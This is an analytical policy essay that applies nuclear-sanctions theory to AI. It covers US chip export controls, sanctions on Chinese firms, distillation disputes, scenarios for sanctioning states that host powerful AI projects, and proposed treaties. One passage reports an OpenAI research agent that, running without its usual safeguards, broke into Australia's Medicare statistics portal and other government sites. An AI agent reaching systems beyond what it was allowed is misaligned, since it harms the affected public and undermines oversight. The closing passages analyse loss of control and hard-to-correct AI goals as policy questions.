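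Libya would probably count as a success under Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's method, since the sender got what it wanted and sanctions contributed. Pape's test is harder to pass, because military force, in this case the invasion of Iraq, could also explain the outcome.

The lifting of US sanctions supports the proliferation explanation of Washington's motive. Muammar Gaddafi had ruled Libya since 1969, and Washington had treated him as an enemy for most of that time, yet it lifted the sanctions while he was still in power, after he had given up the weapons. But he had also accepted responsibility for the Lockerbie bombing and agreed to compensate the families, so the United States had some reason to fear him less as well. The UN sanctions are weak evidence for either explanation because they concerned the bombing, and the Security Council lifted them three months before the weapons announcement.

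### When sanctions harden a target

A target may respond to sanctions by making itself less vulnerable to them. When the United States withheld fuel from South Africa's research reactor in the 1970s, South Africa learned to make its own. A state can also avoid problems with fuel and inspections by building in secret. Miller notes that centrifuges need no reactor and are relatively easy to hide, and that most countries that developed them on their own did so undetected. A strong threat of sanctions might therefore reduce the number of programmes but make the rest harder to find.

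Sanctions that push a target toward self-reliance may still slow it down, because self-reliance takes time and money. The value of the delay depends partly on how the sender uses it. If the sender offers nothing in return for restraint, the target can use the time to become less vulnerable to sanctions.

### Whether targets can trust the offer of relief

The target's rule can include Schelling's point that a threat deters only if it comes with a believable assurance. If s is the chance that the state will suffer the same losses even without a programme, it starts when

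V > (q − s) × L

The dependent state in the earlier example had a V of 20 and an L of 60. With q at 0.8 and s at zero, a programme would add 48 to its expected losses, so it held back. If s rises to 0.5, the threat of sanctions for starting a programme is just as credible, but the state can no longer rely on avoiding them by holding back. A programme now adds only 18 to its expected losses, so the state starts one.

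South Africa's leaders thought stopping their nuclear programme would not end the sanctions, because the sanctions were also a response to apartheid.

In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller describes how American assurances to other states broke down. A 1994 agreement froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, but Washington repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised, including an easing of sanctions. North Korea then secretly began enriching uranium, and the United States abandoned the deal. In 2011 the United States backed the NATO air campaign that helped overthrow Gaddafi, eight years after he had given up his weapons in return for sanctions relief and informal assurances about his security. In 2018 the United States left the Iran deal while Iran was still complying.

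These cases differ in how far the United States was at fault. North Korea broke at least the spirit of its agreement, and the campaign in Libya was a response to Gaddafi's attacks on an uprising, not to his weapons record. A ruler considering disarmament may not care much about the distinction. He sees that Gaddafi gave up his programme and that foreign aircraft later helped to remove him.

CNAS proposes three remedies. The president could consult Congress more closely and let it vote against a deal, so that fewer members would try to undo it later. The government could offer export credits and clearer legal guidance, because banks and companies may stay away even after sanctions end. It could also put non-proliferation ahead of other disputes, and sometimes lift unrelated sanctions in return for nuclear limits. That trade would be easier for a sender that objects mainly to the capability.

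## Classifying the measures already taken over AI

Most government restrictions on other countries' AI so far are American and aimed at China. The broadest are export controls on chips. Sanctions have been rarer and have targeted companies. The questions used for the nuclear cases can be applied to both: whom the sender targets, for what, on what stated ground, and whom it exempts.

AI offers fewer useful comparisons, though. American companies make the strongest models, and their closest rivals are Chinese. No American ally has a comparable project, so nobody can yet tell whether Washington would treat an ally's project as it treats China's.

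### Chip controls from 2022 to early 2026

Developers train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and of equipment for making them. It tightened the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says the purpose was to close loopholes and limit China's access to chips "critical for military advantage". The first controls came about eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they cannot have been a response to a Chinese competitor to ChatGPT. The threat explanation predicts such early action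 against a rival.

The Biden administration came closer to a rule about the capability itself in January 2025, days before it left office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set licence requirements for advanced chips worldwide. It also restricted exports of some models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), the stated aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to destinations that accepted safety and security conditions.

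Even this rule sorted countries by how far Washington trusted them. Eighteen close allies and partners faced few limits, while most others, including friendly states such as Poland and Switzerland, faced caps on how many chips they could buy. If Washington had feared only China, it would have had little reason to cap Switzerland, unless it expected chips sold there to end up in China. The control on weights exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

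The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and partner governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It kept up the pressure on China in other ways, having added more Chinese AI and computing organisations to its Entity List in March 2025. Organisations on the list need special licences to receive certain American goods. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that adversaries would not be allowed to use American technology "to bolster their own militaries and threaten American lives", CyberScoop reported.

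The United States then relaxed one of the controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters had to certify that the United States had enough supply, have the chips tested there by a third party, and check who would use them, including remotely.

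China's AI had advanced a great deal since 2022, so a sender worried mainly about the capability should have tightened its controls. A sender worried mainly about China had no obvious reason to relax them either. The higher cost of restrictions (C in the decision rule) explains the change better. The two governments had agreed a truce in their trade war, Nvidia wanted the sales, and President Trump had said that the US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds.

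### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, so a data centre in Malaysia could lawfully serve a Chinese customer that was not allowed to import the same chips. The law firm Wiley explains this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

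A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that all of the following are true:

- The chips will go into a data centre that gives computing power to companies from Macau or from a country under an American arms embargo.
- What counts is where the customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters.
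- The power provided to such customers exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones.

Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule also covers far smaller projects.

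The control still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Johor buys them for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence for that change of use too. Data centres that already served Chinese developers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

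The second part of the rule now requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up in China. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt in return for monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Singapore without a licence, but a Singaporean company cannot. The requirement applies even though Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States and Singapore is a close military partner.

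In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said it wanted to promote American technology abroad while ensuring that nobody could use it "in ways that threaten U.S. national security". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a more specific passage from the rule about hindering "companies headquartered in countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips. The objection in that passage is to who trains the model, with no distinction between dangerous and harmless models.

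Domestic politics probably affected the timing. In the week before the rule appeared, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and BIS said that Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, fear of damaging relations delayed the measure even though the target was a rival.

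Commerce also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which could face import restrictions. These restrictions would be sanctions on a state, and Malaysia or Singapore would be more likely to face them than China. But they would punish those countries for failing to keep chips from China, not for their own AI.

### Five companies and a trade-secrets law

On 19 October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies and investment funds. One was Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Linwei Ding founded while he was a software engineer at Google. The others were MiraclePlus, a startup investor that had bought a stake in Zhisuan, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus.

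A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026, after prosecutors showed that he had taken more than two thousand pages of confidential material about Google's AI systems. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

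The legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023. Much like the nuclear trigger laws, it makes sanctions mandatory, in this case against foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

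The Act is not specific to AI. The State Department first used it in February 2026, against a Russian, his company and a related firm in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). A Chinese company that had developed the same system Google built, but through its own research, would not have violated the Act.

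Even so, AI may have influenced the choice of case. According to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), the department highlighted Ding's promise to reproduce Google's AI infrastructure in China, and its spokesman called such theft a threat to "economic, foreign policy, and national security interests". Officials have many trade-secret thefts to choose from and may first pursue those that help a rival's AI industry, but the law has been used too few times, only twice, to tell whether they do.

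### The dispute over distillation

The United States may impose wider sanctions over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese companies of collecting huge numbers of answers from their models for this purpose. In July 2026 Bessent said the government would examine prominent Chinese models for stolen intellectual property and had "the ability to sanction them because of this theft". SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) notes that with such sanctions the United States would be targeting Chinese model makers directly for the first time.

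Bessent made his threat within days of the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that matched the best American models. He said the administration supported open-source models and opposed theft. That position does not fit the proliferation explanation, although the timing does. A government that feared the spread of powerful AI would have worried that anyone in the world could download the model, whether or not Moonshot had copied anything.

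Commercial interest explains his remarks better. American businesses had been switching to Chinese models because those models were cheap and good enough. The switch endangered the leading American developers' income and their ability to raise money.

Distillation is also less clearly theft under the trade-secrets law than Ding's conduct. Ding took confidential files, while a developer who distils a model collects answers that the model gives to its users, which may well break the terms of service. American companies distil models too, often to make smaller versions of their own models.

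### China's response

China's commerce ministry called the US threat of sanctions over distillation "AI hegemony", according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). It accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had used Chinese models for distillation. It also pointed out that nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. The ministry further argued that Chinese models had appeared at about the same time as the leading American ones. That timing does not rule out copying, since a developer can learn from an earlier American model while training its own.

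In October the ministry said that China's progress had "nothing to do with" stolen secrets and promised unspecified "necessary measures" over the sanctions on the five companies. That week it also protested against an American order for federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. It called the order discriminatory and an overstretching of national security, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

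China is in effect arguing that the American measures depend on who the target is. The order to federal agencies supports this, because it excludes AI products by the supplier's nationality. But a government has an ordinary reason to be careful about which foreign software handles its data. China's ministry also has as much interest in calling the measures protectionist as Washington has in calling them defensive.

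### Early effects on Chinese developers

Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by late that month, according to two anonymous sources in a Reuters report, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them said that American companies' safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay.

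If that is right, the ministry's denials are hard to accept in full, because safeguards against distillation would hardly delay a company that had not been relying on it. The delay so far would also be partly due to private companies defending their own products, which makes it weak evidence of the effect of government restrictions. The same person expected the new chip rule to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

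Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. It made this worst-case forecast a week after the rule took effect, before existing data centres had to obtain licences. Moonshot might keep some access through licences, data centres below the threshold or evasion.

Earlier controls slowed Chinese developers less than supporters had hoped. Kimi K3 appeared nearly four years after the first controls. Developers also adapt. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of the size and which it says performs as well as models several times larger. The November rule may slow China down for a year or so, but it comes too late to stop China from having advanced AI.

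### Australia and the breached Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending. It retrieved both public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent had got into at least three other Australian government websites.

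Neither the United States nor OpenAI faced sanctions after an OpenAI bot breached Australia's health system, although a foreign power's hackers could have expected them for the same act. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable". He complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said the government was considering "possible law-enforcement and legislative responses", according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

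Australia's main response was to plan new domestic law. In November it announced an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaking security rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. It accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, including one to consider reforming criminal law. One suggestion was to make it an offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

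Several factors could explain the lack of sanctions. The United States protects Australia, so C would have been enormous, and Australian sanctions would barely have affected American AI, so r would have been close to zero. Australia also had little reason to suspect hostile intent, because nobody suggested that the American government had ordered the intrusion. The direct harm was small too. Each of these factors made sanctions less likely, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered most.

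The Australian case shows what a government may do when it objects to a capability held by an ally. The regulator's duties, as announced, would apply to AI companies in general, whatever their country. Australia also has leverage over OpenAI well short of sanctions, because the company is a partner in a planned Sydney data centre that still needs official approval. Tech policy experts told Reuters that planners might now ask harder questions about such projects. Washington may still treat domestic rules as an unfriendly act. It has already denounced Australia's online safety plans as "censorship".

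### Which explanation fits

No state appears to have sanctioned another for building powerful AI. The existing measures restrict chips, punish theft or limit what a government buys for itself.

| Measure | Target | Stated ground | Who is exempt | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022–23 | Mainly China | Military use | Buyers in most allied countries | Threat |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025, never enforced | Most countries | Keeping advanced AI from malicious actors | Eighteen allies and partners, from most limits | Mixed |
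| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Companies from arms-embargoed countries, and buyers in five others | National security and the risk of diversion | American buyers in the five countries, and recommendation systems | Threat |
| Sanctions on five companies, October 2026 | Chinese companies and investors | Theft of trade secrets | Anyone who developed the same technology independently | Commercial |
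| Threat of sanctions over distillation | Chinese model makers | Theft of intellectual property | Open models that copied nothing | Commercial |

The list of arms-embargoed countries is the best evidence that threat drives the chip controls. It includes Cuba, Libya and Sudan, none of which has an advanced AI project. A sender that objected only to the capability would have had no reason to include them. China is on the list because the United States embargoed arms sales to it after the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, so it could accept every proposed AI safety rule and still remain on the list.

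The exemption for American companies is weaker evidence than it looks. The five recognised nuclear powers also exempted themselves, and they may still have thought the spread of the bomb was dangerous. The United States can also regulate its own companies through domestic law, so it doesn't need export controls to do so.

A stronger objection to the proliferation explanation is that Washington abandoned the measures that best fit that explanation. The November rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, the only one of these restrictions that applied to AI models themselves. The administration had also declined to object to open-weight models as such. It had never enforced the control on weights and gained little by repealing it, so a sender seriously worried about the spread of powerful AI would probably have kept or replaced that control.

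Many observers think the measures are part of a military and economic contest and have little to do with safety. Morrison Foerster places the controls within a wider effort to keep China from developing frontier AI for military and civilian purposes. The military part of this reading is a version of the threat explanation, because it depends on what Washington thinks China would do with the power AI might give it. The commercial part is an alternative to that explanation, since the United States could want to hold back a business competitor it did not fear.

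Looking at who loses money from each measure helps to show whether its motive is commercial. Chip controls cost Nvidia sales in one of the world's largest markets, which a government interested only in American profits would be slow to accept, although the controls also help American model makers by holding back their rivals. The exemption for recommendation systems also counts against a purely commercial motive, because Chinese shopping and social media companies compete fiercely with American ones. The threatened sanctions over distillation would cost American model makers nothing and remove some of their cheapest competitors, so a commercial motive explains them well enough.

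A safety measure would instead depend on what a model can do and how well its developer controls it, and would offer access to chips in return for testing and security. It would also have to cover American projects. Johnson connects the new rule with growing concern about AI's use in hacking and weapons design, and some officials may share that concern. But the agent that broke into the Medicare portal belonged to an American company, and the American chip rules would not have made the break-in less likely.

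## Estimating whether a state hosting a powerful AI project would be sanctioned

No state has yet sanctioned another for building powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. An estimate of whether one would do so therefore has to rest on the nuclear cases and the existing chip controls. The target would be the host state, on whose territory a government or a company runs the project. Five questions cover most of what decided the nuclear cases:

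1. Who feels endangered, and by what? Rivals may fear what the host would do with the AI. The host's allies may fear that nobody will be able to control it.
2. Has the host broken a rule? A breach gives senders a reason that other governments can accept, and a trigger law may even require sanctions.
3. What does the host depend on others for? The answer determines how far sanctions could slow the project (r in the decision rule). For AI it mainly means chips, the machines that make them, and finance.
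4. What would sanctions cost the senders? This is C in the rule, and it includes any retaliation.
5. Who can block them? Besides the veto-holders on the Security Council, a key supplier can ruin an embargo by ignoring it.

The first two questions are about whether any government would want sanctions. The other three are about whether that government would impose them, and in the nuclear cases they often mattered more.

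### Two dangers from one project

If a powerful AI project succeeded, its host might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. This threat comes from a particular state, so how much it alarms another government depends on that government's relations with the host. If the developers lost control of the AI, the danger would come from the capability itself, because the AI might harm everyone, including the host's own population, however friendly the host's government was.

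Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival would see its survival at stake whether the host kept or lost control of a vastly more capable AI. The rival therefore does not need to work out which is more likely before acting against the project.

A rival has reason to fear both the host's success and a loss of control over the AI, so its hostility is weak evidence of which it fears more. An ally has much less to fear from the host's success, but as much as anyone to fear from a loss of control. If American allies ever withheld supplies from an American project on safety grounds, that would be good evidence that governments had come to object to the capability itself.

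It is far from certain that a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the leading state would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to an acceptable level, which against a nuclear power requires many difficult technical conditions to hold at once. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that even with very advanced AI, a state could not rely on destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, because it could never test the plan for real and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off networks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that other analysts think espionage would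 soon eliminate any lead.

Fearon's argument is persuasive for states with a secure nuclear arsenal, but most states lack one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more limited advantage, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries with cyberweapons or drones while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. A non-nuclear neighbour would have good reason to fear this, but such neighbours are usually the least able to impose damaging sanctions.

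Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a government might attack a project because it feared a disarming strike that was in fact impossible. Mistaken fears could probably lead to sanctions too, so the first question is what foreign leaders expect the project to make possible, even where experts think they are wrong.

Experts disagree about loss of control as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. But governments may not act on researchers' concern. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in a race would accept a double-digit chance of losing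 control if they thought the alternative was to fall behind. A government that accepts such a risk at home is unlikely to punish another for taking it.

### The United States as host

An American project would alarm the Chinese and Russian governments most. Having private companies run it might not reassure them. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power.

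If the United States hosted the project, it would not break any international rule, because no treaty forbids states from building powerful AI. It would also veto any UN sanctions.

The United States appears to depend heavily on other countries for AI chips. Scher and colleagues report that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them, and two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. If these suppliers' governments acted together, they could probably slow an American project within a few years. But they also depend on the United States. Taiwan could hardly cut off the country it hopes will help defend it, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are American allies.

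Financial sanctions would be weaker still, because the most damaging ones depend on control of the American financial system.

China is the country most likely to sanction the United States over an AI project. It dominates the processing of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts, and it tightened export controls on them during the 2025 trade war. It could do so again, probably alongside penalties on particular companies. The United States would retaliate, and the episode might look much like an ordinary round of the trade war.

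### China as host

The American chip controls suggest Washington already acts on fear of what China would do with advanced AI. It would therefore take less to provoke new measures against China than against any other host. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. If so, American fears go beyond current Chinese policy, though officials may reasonably plan for what China could do later.

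China would not have broken any rule by building powerful AI either. A state seeking a legal basis for sanctions would more likely cite the theft of trade secrets or the evasion of chip controls, as the United States has already done or threatened to do.

China is more exposed to sanctions than the United States because its developers still want foreign chips and rent foreign computing power, and its chipmakers need foreign equipment. But the suppliers have already used much of this leverage. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) judged that a fully Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. A year later, Scher and colleagues noted that China's emerging domestic supply chain was producing some notable AI chips. Each new restriction gives Beijing more reason to expand that supply chain. South Africa responded to restrictions in a similar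 way, by learning to make its own reactor fuel.

Broad sanctions would be a much bigger step than chip controls. China is one of the world's largest trading economies, so cutting its banks off from the dollar would also badly hurt the countries imposing the sanctions, and China could retaliate by withholding rare earths. It can also veto any UN measure. The most likely result is tighter chip controls and more sanctions on particular companies, both of which the United States already uses.

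### A middle power housing foreign data centres

Suppose that a middle power with no veto and no leading AI company of its own houses the data centres where a foreign company, probably American, trains its models. Other governments would have little reason to fear the host as long as the company controlled the models, though they might fear that the host would seize the data centres and copy the models. A loss of control over the AI would endanger them just as much there as in California.

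The attitude of the company's home government would probably determine whether the host state is sanctioned. If Washington approved of the project, it could veto UN sanctions and discourage its allies from imposing their own. China might still punish the host, and could do so with less harm to itself than if it punished the United States, but it would risk pushing the host closer to Washington.

If the United States objected, perhaps because the host had refused inspections or let chips reach China, it could stop licensing chip exports to it. Belfield points out that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation goes out of date within a few years or even months. The host's data centre would soon be full of old hardware. The United States might never need to accuse the host of anything, and would have little need for broad sanctions if withholding chips was enough. If the host retaliated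 by seizing the data centre or turning to Chinese suppliers, it would lose the investment and perhaps American military protection.

### How the same fear leads to different outcomes

The decision rule, r × (t × H + E) > C, shows how much the last three questions matter. Suppose a sender trusts both the United States and the middle power, so t × H is only 10 for each, but greatly fears a loss of control, so E is 500. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented. If sanctions would cut the American project's chance of success by 0.02 and cost the sender 200, the score is 0.02 × 510, or about 10, so the sender does nothing. If sanctions would cut the middle power's chance by 0.6 and cost the sender 20, the score is 306, so the sender acts.

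The sender is equally afraid in both cases, and nearly all of its fear is of the capability, though an observer might conclude that it feared only the weak host.

The percentages below are judgements, because no dataset contains a comparable case. They cover a period of a year or two, and apply only if foreign governments believe the project will reach powerful AI by the end of it.

| Host | UN sanctions | Another government restricts chips, materials or companies because of the project | A major power imposes broad trade or financial sanctions on the state |
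|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Under 1% | About 50%, mostly from China | About 3% |
| China | Under 1% | About 95% | About 15% |
| Middle power, with American approval | Under 1% | About 15% | About 3% |
| Middle power, against American wishes | About 5% | About 95% | About 20% |

The figures in the first column are the most reliable because they depend mainly on the veto. A serious accident would probably change the other figures more than anything else would. If an AI system escaped from an American data centre and caused deaths in Europe, America's allies might restrict supplies that they would never withhold because they feared Washington's intentions.

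Some authors expect rivals to go further if sanctions cannot stop a project. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would sabotage it, beginning with covert cyberattacks and perhaps ending with strikes on data centres. Patell and Guest note that other researchers consider a preventive war very unlikely.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. They have drafted a treaty that would make building it an offence. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council.

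Under the draft, parties would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would need approval for runs above 10²². They would also put every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach the banned level. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, twenty times the limit.

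Several articles bear on sanctions:

- Article I commits each party to help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by other parties to dissuade and prevent such development in states outside the agreement.
- Article VI has parties presume against selling AI chips and the equipment for making them to outsiders.
- Article XI lets the Executive Council call for sanctions when a party breaks the agreement.
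- Article XII lists trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council as steps to try before sabotage or force, except in an emergency.
- Article XV lets a party leave after twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters.

The draft would mainly change the answer to the procedure's second question. A host that trained too large a model would be crossing a line that other governments had already agreed on. The draft would also close a gap that benefited India, Pakistan and Israel, since a state could not escape pressure by refusing to join. Because the parties would treat superintelligence as equally dangerous no matter who had it, the draft is the purest example of the proliferation explanation among the proposals for AI.

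The vetoes would remain a weakness. Executive Council decisions and inspections of suspected secret sites both need consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The drafters respond that both countries would run their own verification, with access to everything the coalition's technical staff learned. Under Article XII, either could also act on credible evidence and face the Council's review afterwards. That would make cheating riskier, but action against a superpower moves quickly from sanctions towards conflict.

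Hendrycks and colleagues had already criticised the idea of a moratorium, arguing that armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective because each side would suspect the other of secret work. The second criticism applies less to the MIRI draft than to a voluntary pause, since much of the draft is about inspection, but the first still applies. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor China currently wants such an agreement, and reply that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger.

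Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think arms control suits AI badly because its civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. The draft avoids part of this problem by limiting all large training runs, whatever their purpose. But inspectors would still see the code and data behind medium-sized runs, which may be more than either power would accept. Vaynman and Volpe would instead have leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that make military AI recognisable. This might calm fears about what a rival's army was doing, but a civilian project could still lose control of its AI.

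### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a narrower arrangement, the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state outside an inspection system run by a new International AI Agency. He models this restriction on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule for nuclear exports. A state that later accepted inspection and passed could buy chips again.

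The agreement needs few members to work. Belfield counts the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the essential suppliers. They would give each chip a unique identity, record every transfer and audit data centres at random. Later chips might check their own location or stop working unless an electronic permit is regularly renewed.

Export controls on chips, like other export controls, would work without an accusation against the host. They would work best against the middle power, which depends entirely on imported chips. They would have little effect on China if Chinese factories could make enough chips. The United States, as the leading supplier, would face pressure only if the other suppliers turned against it.

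Belfield expects three objections to his proposed agreement: that states will smuggle chips or develop their own, that it will unfairly divide the world into states that may have advanced chips and states that may not, and that China will see it as hostile. He suggests that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips but lacked effective rules for advanced AI when he wrote, might resent the limits. His main answer is that the American chip controls already have these drawbacks, whereas the agreement would give an excluded state a way back in.

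That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because it depends on who may join. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely than a universal one. If China had no realistic way to qualify, the agreement would sort states by their relations with Washington, as the chip controls do now. If China offered to accept the same inspections as everyone else, the members' response would indicate whether they objected to the capability or to China.

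### Whether a host could promise restraint

If other governments fear the host's intentions, the host might try to reassure them. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could easily do so.

Suppose that breaking the promise would gain the host G and would bring it a penalty K. It has a material reason to keep its word only if

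K > G

Spending money in advance to show good faith does not help. A host that has already spent S ends up with G − K − S if it breaks its promise and −S if it keeps it, so S does not affect the choice. Patell and Guest add that an aggressive host would also gladly spend S, because other states would then leave it alone until it was strong enough to attack.

Powerful AI makes the condition harder to meet because the host would have more to gain from using its power, which raises G, and other states would be less able to punish it, which lowers K. A penalty of 100 may be more than enough when G is 20 but almost irrelevant when G is 1,000. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. They also describe a type-shift problem, in which leaders change. An honest promise from one president may mean little under the next, or under the same president once he or she has experienced dominance.

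They suggest holding some of the host's assets abroad as security. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. This raises K. But deterring a state with powerful AI might require more assets than any government would agree to put at risk, and such a state might take the chips back by force.

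A promise may still be useful if rivals only partly believe it. A rival's fear depends on whether it thinks a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether the United States would abuse it. If a rival puts these chances at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the combined chance is 0.06. Reassurance that lowers the last figure to 0.1 reduces the total to 0.02, which might be enough to prevent a crisis. Patell and Guest rely on this point, which is the best argument for trying restraint even though the power-shift problem has no good solution.

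Restraint does nothing about loss of control, because a government cannot keep a promise on behalf of an AI that no longer obeys it. In one of the stronger measures that Patell and Guest consider, developers could try to build AI that always refuses to help attack another country and passes the refusal on to every successor it helps to design. This might make loss of control more dangerous, because it would deliberately make the AI's goals harder to change, and people may need to change them to correct a mistake.

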